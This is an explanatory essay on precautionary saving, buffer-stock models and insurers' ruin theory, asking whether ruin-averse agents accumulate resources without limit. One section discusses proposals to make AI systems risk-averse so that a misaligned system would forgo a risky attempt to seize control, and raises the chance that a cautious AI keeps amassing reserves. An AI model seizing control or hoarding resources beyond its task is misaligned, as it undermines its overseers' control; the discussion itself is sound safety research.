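# Precautionary saving, buffer stocks and insurer reserves: does aversion to ruin make an agent accumulate?

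## What ruin and reserves are, and why caution might lead to accumulation

Many people and companies hold money that they have no present plan to use. A worker keeps three months' pay in the bank in case the job disappears. An insurance company holds capital beyond what it expects to pay out in claims, in case a year has far more storms or car crashes than usual. The worker gives up spending that money, and the insurer's owners give up taking it as profit. Economists developed a theory of the worker's behaviour, and actuaries separately developed one of the insurer's. The two theories sometimes differ on whether a cautious agent ever has enough.

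Household reserves are commonly measured against three months of expenses. In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, part of the US central bank's yearly report on household finances, 55 percent of adults said that in 2025 they had an emergency fund covering that amount. Another 15 percent could have covered it by borrowing, selling assets or drawing on other savings, and the remaining 30 percent could not have done so by any of these means.

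The European Union's Solvency II Directive requires insurers to hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases", which means each insurer must have at least a 99.5 percent chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months. The law therefore accepts a small chance of failure. Insurers recalculate the required capital at least once a year, and again whenever their risks change significantly. An insurer whose capital falls below a second, lower minimum and who cannot rebuild it within a short period should lose its authorisation.

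### Ruin, reserve, modest buffer, hoarding

Ruin is a state, reached when resources run out, from which the agent cannot recover or continue. An insurer is ruined if it uses up its capital and loses its authorisation, but not if it loses half its capital and goes on trading. A worker with no savings can often borrow, sell the car or find another job, so running out of savings amounts to ruin only when those options are gone too. For this reason economists usually model a household's disaster as a period of very low spending, while actuaries model an insurer's as the end of the process.

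A reserve, or buffer, consists of resources held to absorb future losses rather than for present use. Insurance writers call it the surplus. Savings for a house or for retirement are not a reserve in this sense, although the distinction is less clear in practice. The Federal Reserve found that 5 percent of non-retired adults had borrowed from a retirement account in the previous year and that 4 percent had cashed money out of one. We cannot tell from a bank balance alone why its owner built it up.

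Economists define precautionary saving as the extra saving that uncertainty causes, compared with what the agent would save if the same expected income were certain. Suppose a worker would save $200 a month from a guaranteed monthly income of $4,000, but $350 if that income varied around an average of $4,000. The precautionary part is $150, since the worker would save the other $200 even with a certain income. The distinction matters because a patient agent with a good rate of return may accumulate wealth even without any risk, and an observer could easily mistake that for caution.

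An agent keeps a modest buffer when it adds to its reserves only up to a level set by the size of the shocks it faces. It hoards when it adds to them with no limit, or with a limit far above the size of those shocks. A worker who saves six months' pay and then goes back to spending the whole salary has a modest buffer. One who has saved thirty years' pay against the risk of a few months' unemployment, and is still saving for that reason, is hoarding.

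The size of a reserve does not by itself show whether an agent holds far more than it needs to guard against ruin. An earthquake insurer may need several times the capital of a car insurer with the same premium income, because one event can hit all its customers at once. No sharp boundary separates an adequate reserve from one far above what is needed, either, so what an agent does once its reserve covers the shocks it can plausibly expect is usually better evidence.

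### Expected utility and discounting

Most of the theory describes choice under risk with expected utility. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If utility rises in a straight line with money, the agent cares only about the average payoff. If the utility function is concave (its second derivative is negative), each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

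Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a choice between $40 for sure and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth $50 on average, so an agent with straight-line utility takes it. If utility is instead the square root of the money received, the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, which is half the square root of 100. This agent takes the $40 and gives up $10 of expected gain for safety. It would prefer any sure sum above $25 to the coin toss, because the square root of 25 is also 5.

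A ruin-averse agent has an objective that makes it give up expected gain to lower its chance of ruin. This overlaps with risk aversion but is not the same. An agent might value every dollar equally as long as it stays in business, but attach a heavy penalty to going broke. With a million dollars in hand, such an agent would accept the coin toss but refuse to bet the whole million on slightly favourable odds.

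Whether an agent accumulates also depends on how much it discounts, meaning how much less it values a benefit the later it comes. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $161 due in five years is worth about $100 today. The agent enjoys money set aside now only later or, if the bad year never arrives, perhaps not at all. Heavy discounting therefore discourages saving, while an agent that does not discount has much less reason to stop. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) treats household saving as a competition between impatience, which reduces wealth, and prudence, the feature of preferences that makes uncertainty raise saving.

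### Three objectives that all pass for ruin aversion

"Averse to ruin" can describe an agent with any of three objectives, which are easy to confuse.

An agent may simply dislike very low consumption, as in the usual household model. It maximises the expected discounted sum of u(c) over all future periods, where c is consumption in a period and u is concave. Ruin has no separate term in this formula; it is just the lowest level of consumption. Its utility can still be extremely low. Carroll and Shanker use a family of utility functions for which consuming nothing has a utility of minus infinity, and such an agent will never borrow more than it could repay in the worst case. But it still wants to consume, and it gains nothing from money it never spends.

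A second kind of agent minimises the chance of ever failing. Actuaries write this chance as ψ(u), where u is the starting reserve, not utility as in economics. This objective places no value on what the agent pays out or consumes along the way. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) points out that ψ(u) ignores when ruin comes and how deep it goes, so a billion-dollar shortfall next week counts the same as a one-dollar shortfall in three centuries.

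The remaining possibility is to maximise the value paid out before failure, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed for insurance companies in 1957. Under his proposal, the insurer maximises the expected total of the discounted dividends its owners receive until it fails. Ruin is bad only because it stops the dividends. *A Perturbation Approach to Optimal Investment, Liability Ratio, and Dividend Strategies* (2020) adds a penalty for the time after ruin. The size of the penalty determines how strongly the insurer avoids ruin, and when it becomes infinite, the insurer chooses a strategy under which it never fails.

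An invented example shows how much these objectives can differ. An agent must choose one plan permanently. "Spend freely" yields 10 units a year with a 5 percent chance of ruin each year, "spend some" yields 4 units with a 1 percent chance, and "spend nothing" yields nothing and has no risk of ruin. The agent discounts at 5 percent a year, and after ruin it lives on 0.1 units a year. For the agent that dislikes low consumption, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the table gives the steady yearly amount that this agent would value as highly as each plan.

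| Plan | Equivalent steady consumption | Chance of ever failing | Discounted payout before ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend freely | 1.0 | 100% | 105 |
| Spend some | 2.2 | 100% | 70 |
| Spend nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Each of the three plans is best on one measure. The payout maximiser spends freely, the agent that dislikes low consumption spends some, and the ruin minimiser spends nothing. The ruin minimiser is indifferent between the other two plans, even though ruin takes 20 years on average under one and 100 under the other, because a constant yearly risk makes ruin certain eventually under both.

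The same clash appears in more general models. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* considers an insurer whose surplus must follow a given probability distribution at a fixed date. The insurer gets the most value from its dividends by paying a lot at the start and less as the date approaches, but it minimises its chance of ruin by paying little at first and more later.

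The example leaves out the reserve. In the full problem, the chance of ruin depends on how much the agent holds, so the agent has to decide at every moment whether to add more. When it should stop depends on which of the three objectives it has, so knowing only that an agent fears ruin is not enough to predict what it will accumulate.

### Where the theories came from

The insurance side began in Sweden with the actuary Filip Lundberg. According to Englund and Martin-Löf, in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, his 1903 doctoral thesis described an insurer's total claims as what is now called a compound Poisson process, in which claims arrive at random moments and each has a random size. Lundberg studied the probability of ruin itself in work of 1926, though histories often date ruin theory from the thesis. In the 1926 work he also remarked that an insurer needs to vary its premium rate to prevent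 an "overflow", a point that risk theorists took up only much later.

Lundberg's notation was so idiosyncratic that many readers gave up. According to the *Obituary on Harald Cramer*, it is doubtful that anyone would have understood Lundberg correctly without the 22-page review that the mathematician Harald Cramér published in 1926. Cramér's monographs of 1930 and 1955 then turned the work into a coherent theory, and the chance of ruin became the standard test of an insurer's stability. De Finetti's 1957 proposal began as an objection to that test. According to *Optimal periodic dividend strategies for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (2020), he argued that real companies eventually pay profits to their owners, so a calculation without dividends does not give the chance that any actual company will fail.

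*A Possibilistic and Probabilistic Approach to Precautionary Saving* (Georgescu, Cristóbal-Campoamor and Lucia-Casademunt, 2017) traces the theory of saving under uncertainty to Hayne Leland (1968) and Agnar Sandmo (1970), who found that how risk changes the best amount to save depends on the third derivative of the utility function. In 1990, Miles Kimball named the relevant property "prudence" and introduced a way to measure it.

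Angus Deaton introduced the term "buffer stock" in 1991 for the saving of impatient people who cannot borrow and whose income fluctuates temporarily. A year later, Christopher Carroll showed by numerical simulation that the same behaviour can arise without a borrowing limit. He also defined the target as the level of resources, relative to normal income, at which the agent expects that level to stay the same. Carroll and Shanker note that Milton Friedman had informally described the elements of this behaviour in 1957.

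### The question about AI agents

People often assume that a cautious person wants little and will take a sure thing over a chance at a big prize. Some AI safety proposals rely on a similar assumption. Forethought's essay argues for training AI systems to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last, so that even a system with goals its developers never intended would choose modest, reliable pay over a risky attempt to seize control. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have begun training language models to have such preferences in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.

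Cautious people and firms often save because they are cautious. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI system still prefers more resources to fewer, other things equal, and might save what it earns. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that can be ruined: each has a budget that rises and falls with its results, and it must stop for good if the budget reaches zero. Insurers face almost the same mathematical problem. An agent that would give up expected gain to avoid ruin might build a buffer to fit its likely losses and then turn to other things, or it might keep adding to the buffer for as long as it runs.

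## Prudence: why risk aversion alone does not make an agent save

A two-period model is enough to check whether risk aversion makes an agent save. The agent has wealth w today and will receive income y tomorrow. It saves s, so it consumes w − s today and s + y tomorrow. Suppose savings earn no interest and the agent does not discount the future, so neither returns nor impatience can affect the answer. The agent picks s to maximise u(w − s) + E[u(s + y)], where E is the average over the possible incomes.

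At the best choice, the agent gains nothing by moving one more dollar into the future. The utility that the dollar would bring today equals the utility it adds tomorrow, on average:

u′(w − s) = E[u′(s + y)]

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one extra dollar of consumption. For a risk-averse agent, u′ falls as consumption rises. The left side therefore grows and the right side shrinks as s increases, so only one s makes them equal.

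If tomorrow's income becomes risky but keeps the same average, the value of an extra dollar today does not change at the original level of saving. The expected value of an extra dollar tomorrow rises if marginal utility, u′, is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at low consumption and flattens out at high consumption. A bad outcome then raises the value of a dollar by more than an equally large good outcome lowers it (an instance of Jensen's inequality), so the agent saves more. If u′ is a straight line, the two changes cancel and saving stays the same.

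Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, was the first to show that risk aversion alone does not make an agent save against income risk, but that risk aversion combined with convex marginal utility does. Risk aversion only requires marginal utility, u′, to fall as consumption rises. If marginal utility is also convex, it falls more and more slowly, which means that the third derivative of utility, u‴, is positive. Miles Kimball later named this condition prudence.

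### A risk-averse agent that saves nothing extra

An agent with quadratic utility is risk-averse but not prudent. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, use the function u(c) = 100c − c², which has marginal utility 100 − 2c. Suppose an agent with this function has 20 today and will have either 10 or 30 tomorrow, with equal probability. It would prefer a sure 20 tomorrow, which has a utility of 1,600, to the gamble, which has an average utility of 1,500. But its marginal utility is 80 at 10 and 40 at 30, which averages 60, the same as at a sure 20, so the agent saves nothing.

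Saving makes the agent richer when the gamble arrives, but it does not shrink the gamble, since tomorrow's consumption will vary by 10 in either direction however much the agent saves. Being richer does not help the quadratic agent bear the risk, because the gamble lowers its expected utility by 100 units at every level of wealth. A prudent agent loses less expected utility from the same gamble when it is richer, so it moves wealth into the period when it bears the risk. *The theory of precautionary saving* (Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti, 2019) gives this as one of several interpretations of prudence.

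Quadratic utility is a strange description of anyone's tastes, though, because the function above peaks at a consumption of 50, and consuming more than that makes the agent worse off. For marginal utility to stay positive and keep falling at every level of consumption, its curve has to flatten out somewhere. So risk aversion does not imply prudence, but most utility functions economists use have both.

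Ventura and Horioka argue that risk aversion alone can sometimes produce precautionary saving. In their first example, the quadratic agent has 20 today and an equal chance of receiving 20 or nothing tomorrow, and it saves 5. But the possible loss lowers its expected income tomorrow from 20 to 10, and an agent certain of receiving 10 would also save 5 to even out its consumption. The risk therefore adds no precautionary saving when expected income is held fixed. Ventura and Horioka themselves attribute the saving to the fall in expected income and give it a separate name.

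Their second example keeps average income fixed and adds a market in which the agent can trade claims on tomorrow's income. The agent buys a safe asset and pays for it entirely by selling claims on the good outcome. It ends up with no risk and more of the safe asset, but it consumes exactly as much today as before, so it has insured itself without giving up any present consumption to build a reserve.

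Outside expected utility, the link between risk aversion and saving changes. Ventura and Horioka cite a 1987 result by Menahem Yaari for agents that weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities. Suppose an agent with quadratic utility has 100 today and an equal chance of 50 or 150 tomorrow, but treats the bad outcome as if it had a 60 percent chance. It then behaves as if its average income tomorrow were 90, and saves 5 without any prudence.

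### How much a prudent agent saves

Kimball measured the strength of the motive by taking the standard measure of risk aversion one derivative higher. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, and absolute prudence is −u‴/u″. He also defined a precautionary premium, the sure cut in future income that would raise saving as much as the risk does. As Baiardi and colleagues set out, for small risks this premium is about half the variance of income times absolute prudence. In the two-period model, an agent facing a sure cut in future income spreads it evenly over both periods, so the extra saving is half the premium, or about a quarter of the variance times prudence.

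This saving changes with wealth very differently under the two most common families of utility functions. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), marginal utility is c^(−γ), where γ measures risk aversion, and absolute prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the agent becomes less prudent towards a fixed-size risk as its consumption rises. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1.

Take an agent with log utility, wealth of 100, and a certain income of 100 tomorrow. It saves nothing, because its consumption is already even. If the income is instead 50 or 150 at even odds, the condition for the best choice becomes

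1/(100 − s) = ½ [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

which simplifies to s² + 100s = 1,250, so s is about 11.2. The agent gives up 11 percent of today's consumption purely because of the risk. If wealth and average income were both 1,000 and income still varied by 50 either way, it would save only about 1.2. This decline is one of the things that allows an agent to have a target wealth.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the kind of preference that some researchers propose training into AI systems, utility is −e^(−αc), and risk aversion and prudence both equal α at every level of consumption. If income follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−αy) is e^(−αμ + α²σ²/2). Putting this into the condition for the best choice and taking logarithms gives

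w − s = s + μ − ασ²/2, so s = (w − μ)/2 + ασ²/4

The first term is what the agent would save if its income were certain. The second is precautionary saving, which does not depend on wealth, w. The amount the agent adds in response to a single risk is small. With α = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 50, it is 6.25, whether the agent owns a hundred dollars or a billion.

The formula depends on letting consumption go negative. With wealth and mean income of 100, the agent in the example would have negative consumption about 1.7 percent of the time. Muraviev and Wüthrich (2012), in *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption*, rule out negative consumption and still find that uninsurable income risk makes the agent consume less today.

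Differentiating absolute risk aversion shows that it falls as the agent gets richer exactly when prudence is larger than risk aversion. Most people would probably pay less to avoid a given bet if they were richer, which would make them prudent. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) derives its result on income risk from a version of the assumption that risk aversion falls with wealth.

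Strong prudence can also make an agent save more when its future income becomes riskier, even if the average rises. Light and Perlroth (2021), in *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders*, give conditions under which this happens. Facing 50 or 1,000 at even odds, the log agent still saves about 1.7, whereas it would borrow 212.5 against a certain income of 525, the average of the two. It would save something however large the good outcome was, because the even chance of having only 50 already makes a dollar tomorrow worth as much as a dollar today.

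### Loss aversion and borrowing limits

Some agents save against risk for reasons other than a positive third derivative. A loss-averse agent minds falling below a reference point more than it enjoys rising above it. Suppose each dollar of consumption adds 2 units of utility below 100 and 1 unit above it, and tomorrow's income is 50 or 150 with equal probability. A saved dollar then adds 1.5 units on average. An agent with 100 today saves nothing, because each dollar cut from consumption would lose it 2 units. An agent with 120 saves 20, because it loses only 1 unit per dollar until consumption falls to 100. Loss aversion can therefore lead to saving or prevent it, depending on how much the agent has today.

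A borrowing limit has a more systematic effect. Carroll, Holm and Kimball (2020), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, show that it can make an agent act prudently even when its utility function is quadratic. This is because an agent at its limit has to absorb a loss all at once, while a richer agent can spread it over several periods.

In a three-period version of the model, for example, a quadratic agent receives 100 in the first period, 50 or 150 in the second, and a certain 100 in the third. If it can borrow freely, it still saves nothing in the first period, because it can spread any shortfall over the second and third. If it cannot borrow, it can spend only its income and savings in a bad second period, so it saves about 7.1 in the first, even though u‴ is zero.

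For quadratic utility, this induced prudence exists only around the level of wealth at which the borrowing limit starts to bind. An agent saves nothing extra if all its possible incomes keep its wealth far from that level. Carroll and colleagues also find that limits and risks can substitute for one another. For example, a retiree who fears large medical bills may save so much that a ban on borrowing no longer makes any difference.

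### When the savings themselves are at risk

In all these examples the reserve is safe and only income varies. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with a safe job to save less than one with an uncertain job, whereas Alfred Marshall blamed the "thriftlessness of early times" on insecurity, picturing a peasant who stores up a little wealth only for someone stronger to take it. Sandmo argued that they were discussing different risks. Boulding's worker faces risk in his income but can count on his savings. Marshall's peasant may lose the savings themselves, so the more he saves, the more he has at stake.

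Risk in the return on savings therefore has two opposing effects. It makes saving less attractive, because the return on each dollar is uncertain. It also makes a very poor future possible, which gives the agent a reason to save more. According to Baiardi and colleagues, if the agent has no other future income, relative prudence (absolute prudence times consumption) must exceed 2 for the second effect to be larger. Under CRRA, relative prudence is γ + 1 (Carroll and Kimball 2006, *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*), so saving rises only if γ is above 1.

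The table compares the two kinds of risk for three CRRA agents with wealth of 100. In the middle column, tomorrow's income is 50 or 150 instead of a guaranteed 100. In the last column, the agent has no income tomorrow, and each dollar saved becomes 50 cents or $1.50 instead of a guaranteed dollar.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Change in saving from income risk | Change in saving from return risk |
|---|---|---|
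| 0.5 | +8.9 | −1.7 |
| 1 (log utility) | +11.2 | 0 |
| 2 | +14.8 | +3.6 |

All three agents are prudent and save more against income risk. Only the most risk-averse agent also saves more when the savings are at risk, and the increase is much smaller.

In these examples γ sets both the agent's risk aversion and its willingness to shift consumption between periods. Selden and Wei (2024), in *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk*, separate the two attitudes and let the agent choose between a safe and a risky asset. Total saving then rises with the risk only if the agent's willingness to shift consumption over time is low (an elasticity of intertemporal substitution below 1). Selden and Wei also object to calling every increase in saving precautionary, because an agent that buys more of a risky asset creates some of the risk it faces.

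### An agent that fears only ruin

The theory so far assumes smooth utility functions. It is harder to apply to an agent that values every dollar equally but suffers a fixed penalty if it is ruined. This agent's marginal utility is constant except at the ruin threshold, where utility jumps. The third derivative of its utility function is zero wherever it exists, so the agent has no prudence by the textbook measure.

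An agent whose only aversion to risk is a penalty for ruin can still save. Suppose it has $100 today, will receive $50 or $150 tomorrow with equal probability, and is ruined if it has less than $60 tomorrow. It values a dollar tomorrow at 95 cents today, so each dollar saved costs it 5 cents. If tomorrow's income were certain to be $100, it would save nothing. With the risky income, saving $10 guarantees survival at a cost of 50 cents, which is worthwhile if the penalty for ruin is larger than about $1.05. The agent saves exactly $10, because an eleventh dollar would cost another 5 cents without reducing the risk of ruin. Sandmo similarly described savings under income risk as a buffer that keeps future consumption from falling below some minimum.

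Risk can also make the same kind of agent save less, which never happens to a prudent agent facing income risk in the two-period model. Suppose the penalty is 3 and tomorrow's income is a certain 40. The agent saves 20 to reach the threshold, which costs 1 and avoids a discounted penalty of 2.85. Now suppose the income is 20 or 60 with equal probability. The agent would have to save 40 to be sure of surviving, at a cost of 2, while saving nothing carries an expected discounted penalty of about 1.4, so it saves nothing. With a penalty of 5, the same risk would instead raise its savings from 20 to 40.

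When losses have no maximum, no reserve guarantees survival, and the agent saves until another dollar lowers the chance of ruin by too little to be worth 5 cents. If income is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, the threshold is still 60, and the penalty is 100, an agent with enough wealth saves about 77. That leaves roughly a 1 percent chance of ruin. Making the penalty ten times as large raises savings to only about 118, because very large losses are so rare under a normal distribution.

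## Buffer-stock saving: when wealth has a target and when it grows without limit

A two-period model cannot show whether an agent ever stops adding to its reserve, because the agent saves only once. In a model with many years, the agent decides each year whether to add to its savings, keep them level or spend some. This decision depends on three numbers. The first is R, the amount a dollar saved grows to in a year, which is 1.04 dollars when interest is 4 percent. The second is β, the weight the agent gives to utility next year relative to the same utility now. The third is γ, the agent's risk aversion under CRRA preferences.

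An agent facing no risk would save until a dollar spent today was worth as much to it as R dollars spent next year, discounted by β. Its consumption would then change each year by a factor of (Rβ)^(1/γ), the patience factor. If this factor is below 1, the agent prefers to consume more now and less later, so with a steady income it runs down its wealth. If the factor is above 1, the agent postpones consumption and its wealth grows.

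### A worker who could lose all her pay

*A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Toche, 2009) reduces all risk to a single event. Each year a worker has a small chance, q, of losing her job for good, after which she lives on her savings. (The same model could describe a country that depends on one export whose price might collapse.) She then faces no further uncertainty and spends the same share of her savings every year, k = 1 − (Rβ)^(1/γ)/R.

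Suppose interest is 4 percent, β is 0.92, γ is 2, q is 2 percent, and her pay never changes. Without the risk of losing her job, she would be impatient enough to let her consumption fall by about 2 percent a year. Now suppose she faces that risk, has savings worth five years' pay, and keeps them level by spending only her pay and interest. She consumes 1.19 times her pay, and would have to cut this to 0.30 times her pay if she lost the job. Each dollar would then be worth 16 times as much to her. Even a 2 percent chance of this makes a dollar saved worth about 25 percent more to her than a dollar spent, so she adds to her savings.

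With savings of 40 years' pay, losing the job would cut her consumption only from 2.54 to 2.38 times her old pay. A dollar saved is now worth 4 percent less to her than a dollar spent, so she draws her savings down. She is equally impatient in both cases, but she has much more reason to be cautious when she has little. Impatience and caution balance at 14.5 years' pay, which is her target wealth, and she moves towards it from above and below.

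At the target, her consumption stays level for as long as she keeps the job. A dollar spent and a dollar saved are then worth the same to her when

1 = Rβ[(1 − q) + qD^γ]

where D is her consumption with the job divided by her consumption just after losing it. This equation fixes D, and therefore how large a fall in consumption she is willing to risk. For constant pay, Carroll and Toche's exact formula for target savings, measured in years of pay, simplifies to

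target = 1 / (kD − (1 − 1/R))

The table applies it to workers who differ only in β.

| β | Patience factor | Target savings (years of pay) | Fall in consumption if the job goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.940 | 4.4 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.967 | 9.2 | 52% |
| 0.92 | 0.978 | 14.5 | 45% |
| 0.94 | 0.989 | 30 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 57 | 21% |
| 0.96 | 0.999 | 433 | 4% |
| 0.97 | 1.004 | none | – |

These targets are large because the worker could lose all her future pay, which is worth about 26 years' pay at 4 percent interest. A reserve of 9 or 14 years' pay is in proportion to that risk. A reserve of 433 years' pay is about 17 times the largest loss she could suffer, and it would protect her from almost any fall in consumption. A worker with β of 0.96 has a target, but she is still hoarding. She would need centuries to reach it, so over any practical period she would look just like someone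 with no target.

The target also depends on the risk of job loss and on pay growth. With β at 0.92, lowering the chance of job loss to 1 percent reduces the target from 14.5 to 9.9 years' pay, and raising it to 5 percent increases the target to 23. With β at 0.96, pay growth of 3 percent a year while the job lasts reduces the target from 433 years' pay to about 14, because a worker who expects to be richer later has less reason to save now.

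With constant pay and β at 0.92, doubling γ to 4 raises the target from 14.5 to about 36 years' pay. In this model greater risk aversion makes the target larger but cannot remove it. With constant pay, the patience factor is below 1 whenever Rβ is below 1, whatever γ is, so the target disappears only if the agent is patient enough that Rβ is at least 1.

### Lasting and passing shocks

Real incomes change in more complicated ways. In Carroll and Shanker's model, income has a lasting part and a passing part. Each year the lasting part is multiplied by an average growth factor, G, and by a random shock, ψ, which averages 1 and covers events such as a promotion or the collapse of a trade. The passing part, ξ, also averages 1 and covers events such as a bonus or a few months off sick. It has a small chance of being zero, in which case the agent earns nothing that year.

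Because of this chance, the agent never spends its last dollar and never borrows. Carroll and Shanker show that as the chance shrinks towards zero, their agent behaves more and more like Deaton's consumers, who cannot borrow. In another model, Wang, Wang and Yang find that large, sudden drops in earnings matter much more for saving than constant small fluctuations.

Carroll and Shanker measure everything relative to the lasting part of income. If m is the agent's resources (savings plus this year's income) and c its consumption, both as multiples of lasting income, then next year's resources are

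m′ = (R / Gψ)(m − c) + ξ

Income growth lowers m′ because the agent compares the same savings with a larger income.

As the agent gets very rich, its income pays for a smaller and smaller share of its consumption, so income risk hardly matters to it. Its behaviour then approaches that of an agent without risk, and its wealth grows by the patience factor, (Rβ)^(1/γ), each year. Whether its wealth falls relative to income therefore depends on whether this factor is smaller than income growth:

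(Rβ)^(1/γ) / G < 1

Carroll and Shanker call this growth impatience. An agent with almost nothing, by contrast, fears a year without income so much that it saves, and its resources are expected to rise. At some level in between, the two tendencies cancel.

An agent in this model can have a finite wealth target even though it regards running out as infinitely bad. It avoids running out by never spending everything. Beyond that, each additional dollar protects it from less serious shortfalls, and an impatient agent eventually prefers to spend the dollar.

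In the baseline calibration, R is 1.04, β is 0.96, γ is 2 and G is 1.03. Both kinds of shock have a standard deviation of about 10 percent, and income is zero in one year out of 200. The patience factor is 0.999, and dividing it by income growth gives 0.970, which satisfies growth impatience. The theory also gives limits for how much of an extra dollar the agent spends, from about 93 cents when it has almost nothing, because a little more wealth relieves much of its fear, to about 4 cents when it is very rich.

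Growth impatience guarantees a target for a whole population of such agents, in the sense that their total wealth and total income can grow at the same rate. A single agent needs a stronger condition to have a target of its own:

((Rβ)^(1/γ) / G) × E[1/ψ] < 1

E[1/ψ] is always above 1 when lasting shocks exist. If ψ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but 1/ψ is 2 or 0.67 and averages 1.33. When an agent's income halves, its ratio of savings to income doubles even if it saves nothing more. In the baseline calibration, the left side is 0.980, so the individual target exists.

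Carroll and Shanker then quadruple the variance of the lasting shocks. The left side rises to about 1.01, and the individual target disappears while the population's remains. The ratio rises on average only because some agents' incomes collapse. Those agents then have little weight in the population's total income, so the population as a whole can stay in balance. Carroll and Shanker reject the explanation that the larger risk frightens agents into endless saving, because precaution against income risk is negligible for the very rich.

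An agent can lack an individual target in this technical sense without hoarding wealth. In the same calibration, a very rich agent's dollar wealth is expected to fall by just under 0.1 percent a year, even though its expected ratio of wealth to income rises by about 1 percent. The calibration also satisfies a condition from Adam Szeidl under which the distribution of ratios across the population stabilizes.

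Lasting shocks on their own give an impatient agent little reason to hold a reserve, because savings that could carry someone through one bad year can only delay the adjustment to a permanently lower income. In Deaton's model with only lasting shocks, any savings are expected to shrink towards zero, and if they reach zero, they stay there (Carroll 2001, *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*).

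Adding temporary shocks makes the target positive again. Because the target is a ratio of wealth to income, its dollar value rises with income. When their income rises permanently by a dollar, Carroll's simulated consumers at first spend only about 75 to 92 cents more, because they now need a larger reserve.

### How close the two outcomes are

If income does not grow and all shocks are temporary, the individual and population conditions both reduce to Rβ < 1. With R = 1.04 and γ = 2, an agent with β = 0.96 has a patience factor of 0.9992, so its wealth has a target. An agent with β = 0.97 has a factor of 1.0044, so its wealth grows without limit. The first agent's discount rate is about 4.2 percent a year, slightly above the 4 percent interest rate, and the second's is about 3.1 percent, below it.

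An observer would have trouble telling these two agents apart. Once the more patient agent is very rich, its wealth grows by only 0.44 percent a year, doubling every 158 years. If the less patient agent somehow became equally rich, its wealth would shrink by 0.08 percent a year.

Whether an agent has a wealth target depends on income growth. If income grows by 3 percent a year, both agents have targets, because even the more patient one's wealth grows more slowly than its income. When income grows, greater risk aversion can create a target where none existed. If β is 0.99 and income grows by 1 percent a year, an agent with γ of 2 has a patience factor of 1.015, so its wealth outgrows its income. With γ at 4, the factor is 1.007, which is below the income growth factor of 1.01, so a target exists. A higher γ also makes the agent less willing to postpone consumption, and for the very rich only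 this effect matters.

Deaths can also limit a population's wealth. Carroll and Shanker show that if nobody inherits, each survivor's wealth only has to grow more slowly than the rate of income growth and the death rate combined. For the agents with β of 0.97 and no income growth, a death rate above 0.44 percent a year would be enough, provided β already allows for the chance of dying. Any agent that survived long enough would still become arbitrarily rich.

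### When Rβ is 1 or more

In *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, Chamberlain and Wilson (2000) study the case where Rβ is 1 or more. Their agent lives forever, is risk-averse and has bounded utility, and its income can follow almost any random process. They prove that if Rβ is above 1, the agent's consumption grows without limit with probability 1, as long as it has some chance of receiving an income. If Rβ is exactly 1, the same happens provided that its income stays risky enough. This means that at every date, whatever the agent has learned, there must be at least some fixed chance that the discounted value of its future income falls outside any sufficiently narrow range.

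The table combines this theorem with the results for impatient CRRA agents. It applies when average income does not grow and all shocks are temporary.

| | Certain income | Risky income |
|---|---|---|
| Rβ below 1 | Wealth runs down | Wealth has a target |
| Rβ exactly 1 | Wealth stays constant | Wealth grows without limit |
| Rβ above 1 | Wealth grows without limit | Wealth grows without limit |

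In the bottom row, wealth grows because the agent is patient, and it would grow even without risk. Risk changes the outcome in the other two rows. It leads an impatient agent to hold a reserve, and it makes wealth grow without limit instead of staying constant when patience and the rate of return exactly balance.

The proof for the middle row starts with how much the agent values one more dollar of wealth. The agent can always keep the dollar for a year, so when Rβ = 1, the dollar's value today is at least its expected value next year. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that this value must converge to a finite limit, because it is never negative and never rises on average.

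If the value of another dollar settled at some level above zero, the agent's consumption would settle too. But because income stays risky, either shortfalls would add up to debts that the agent cannot carry, or surpluses would add up to ever larger wealth, which would make it better to consume more. The value of another dollar must therefore fall to zero, which requires consumption to grow without limit.

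Chamberlain and Wilson warn against attributing this result to risk-averse people saving more. In one of their examples, a risk-averse agent with quadratic utility and a limited lifespan consumes its income every year. They also admit that they found no explanation of the infinite-horizon result that doesn't rely on theorems like Doob's.

In 1976, Jack Schechtman studied a case that isolates the effect of fear on saving. His agent cannot borrow, and it neither discounts the future nor earns interest, so Rβ is 1. As its lifespan lengthens, its consumption converges to its average income, while its wealth grows without limit. This wealth does not raise its long-run consumption and serves only to smooth out bad years. Marilda Sotomayor showed in 1984 that both wealth and consumption grow without limit when the agent discounts and earns interest at the same rate, if each year's income is an independent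 draw from the same distribution. Chamberlain and Wilson extended this result to much more general incomes.

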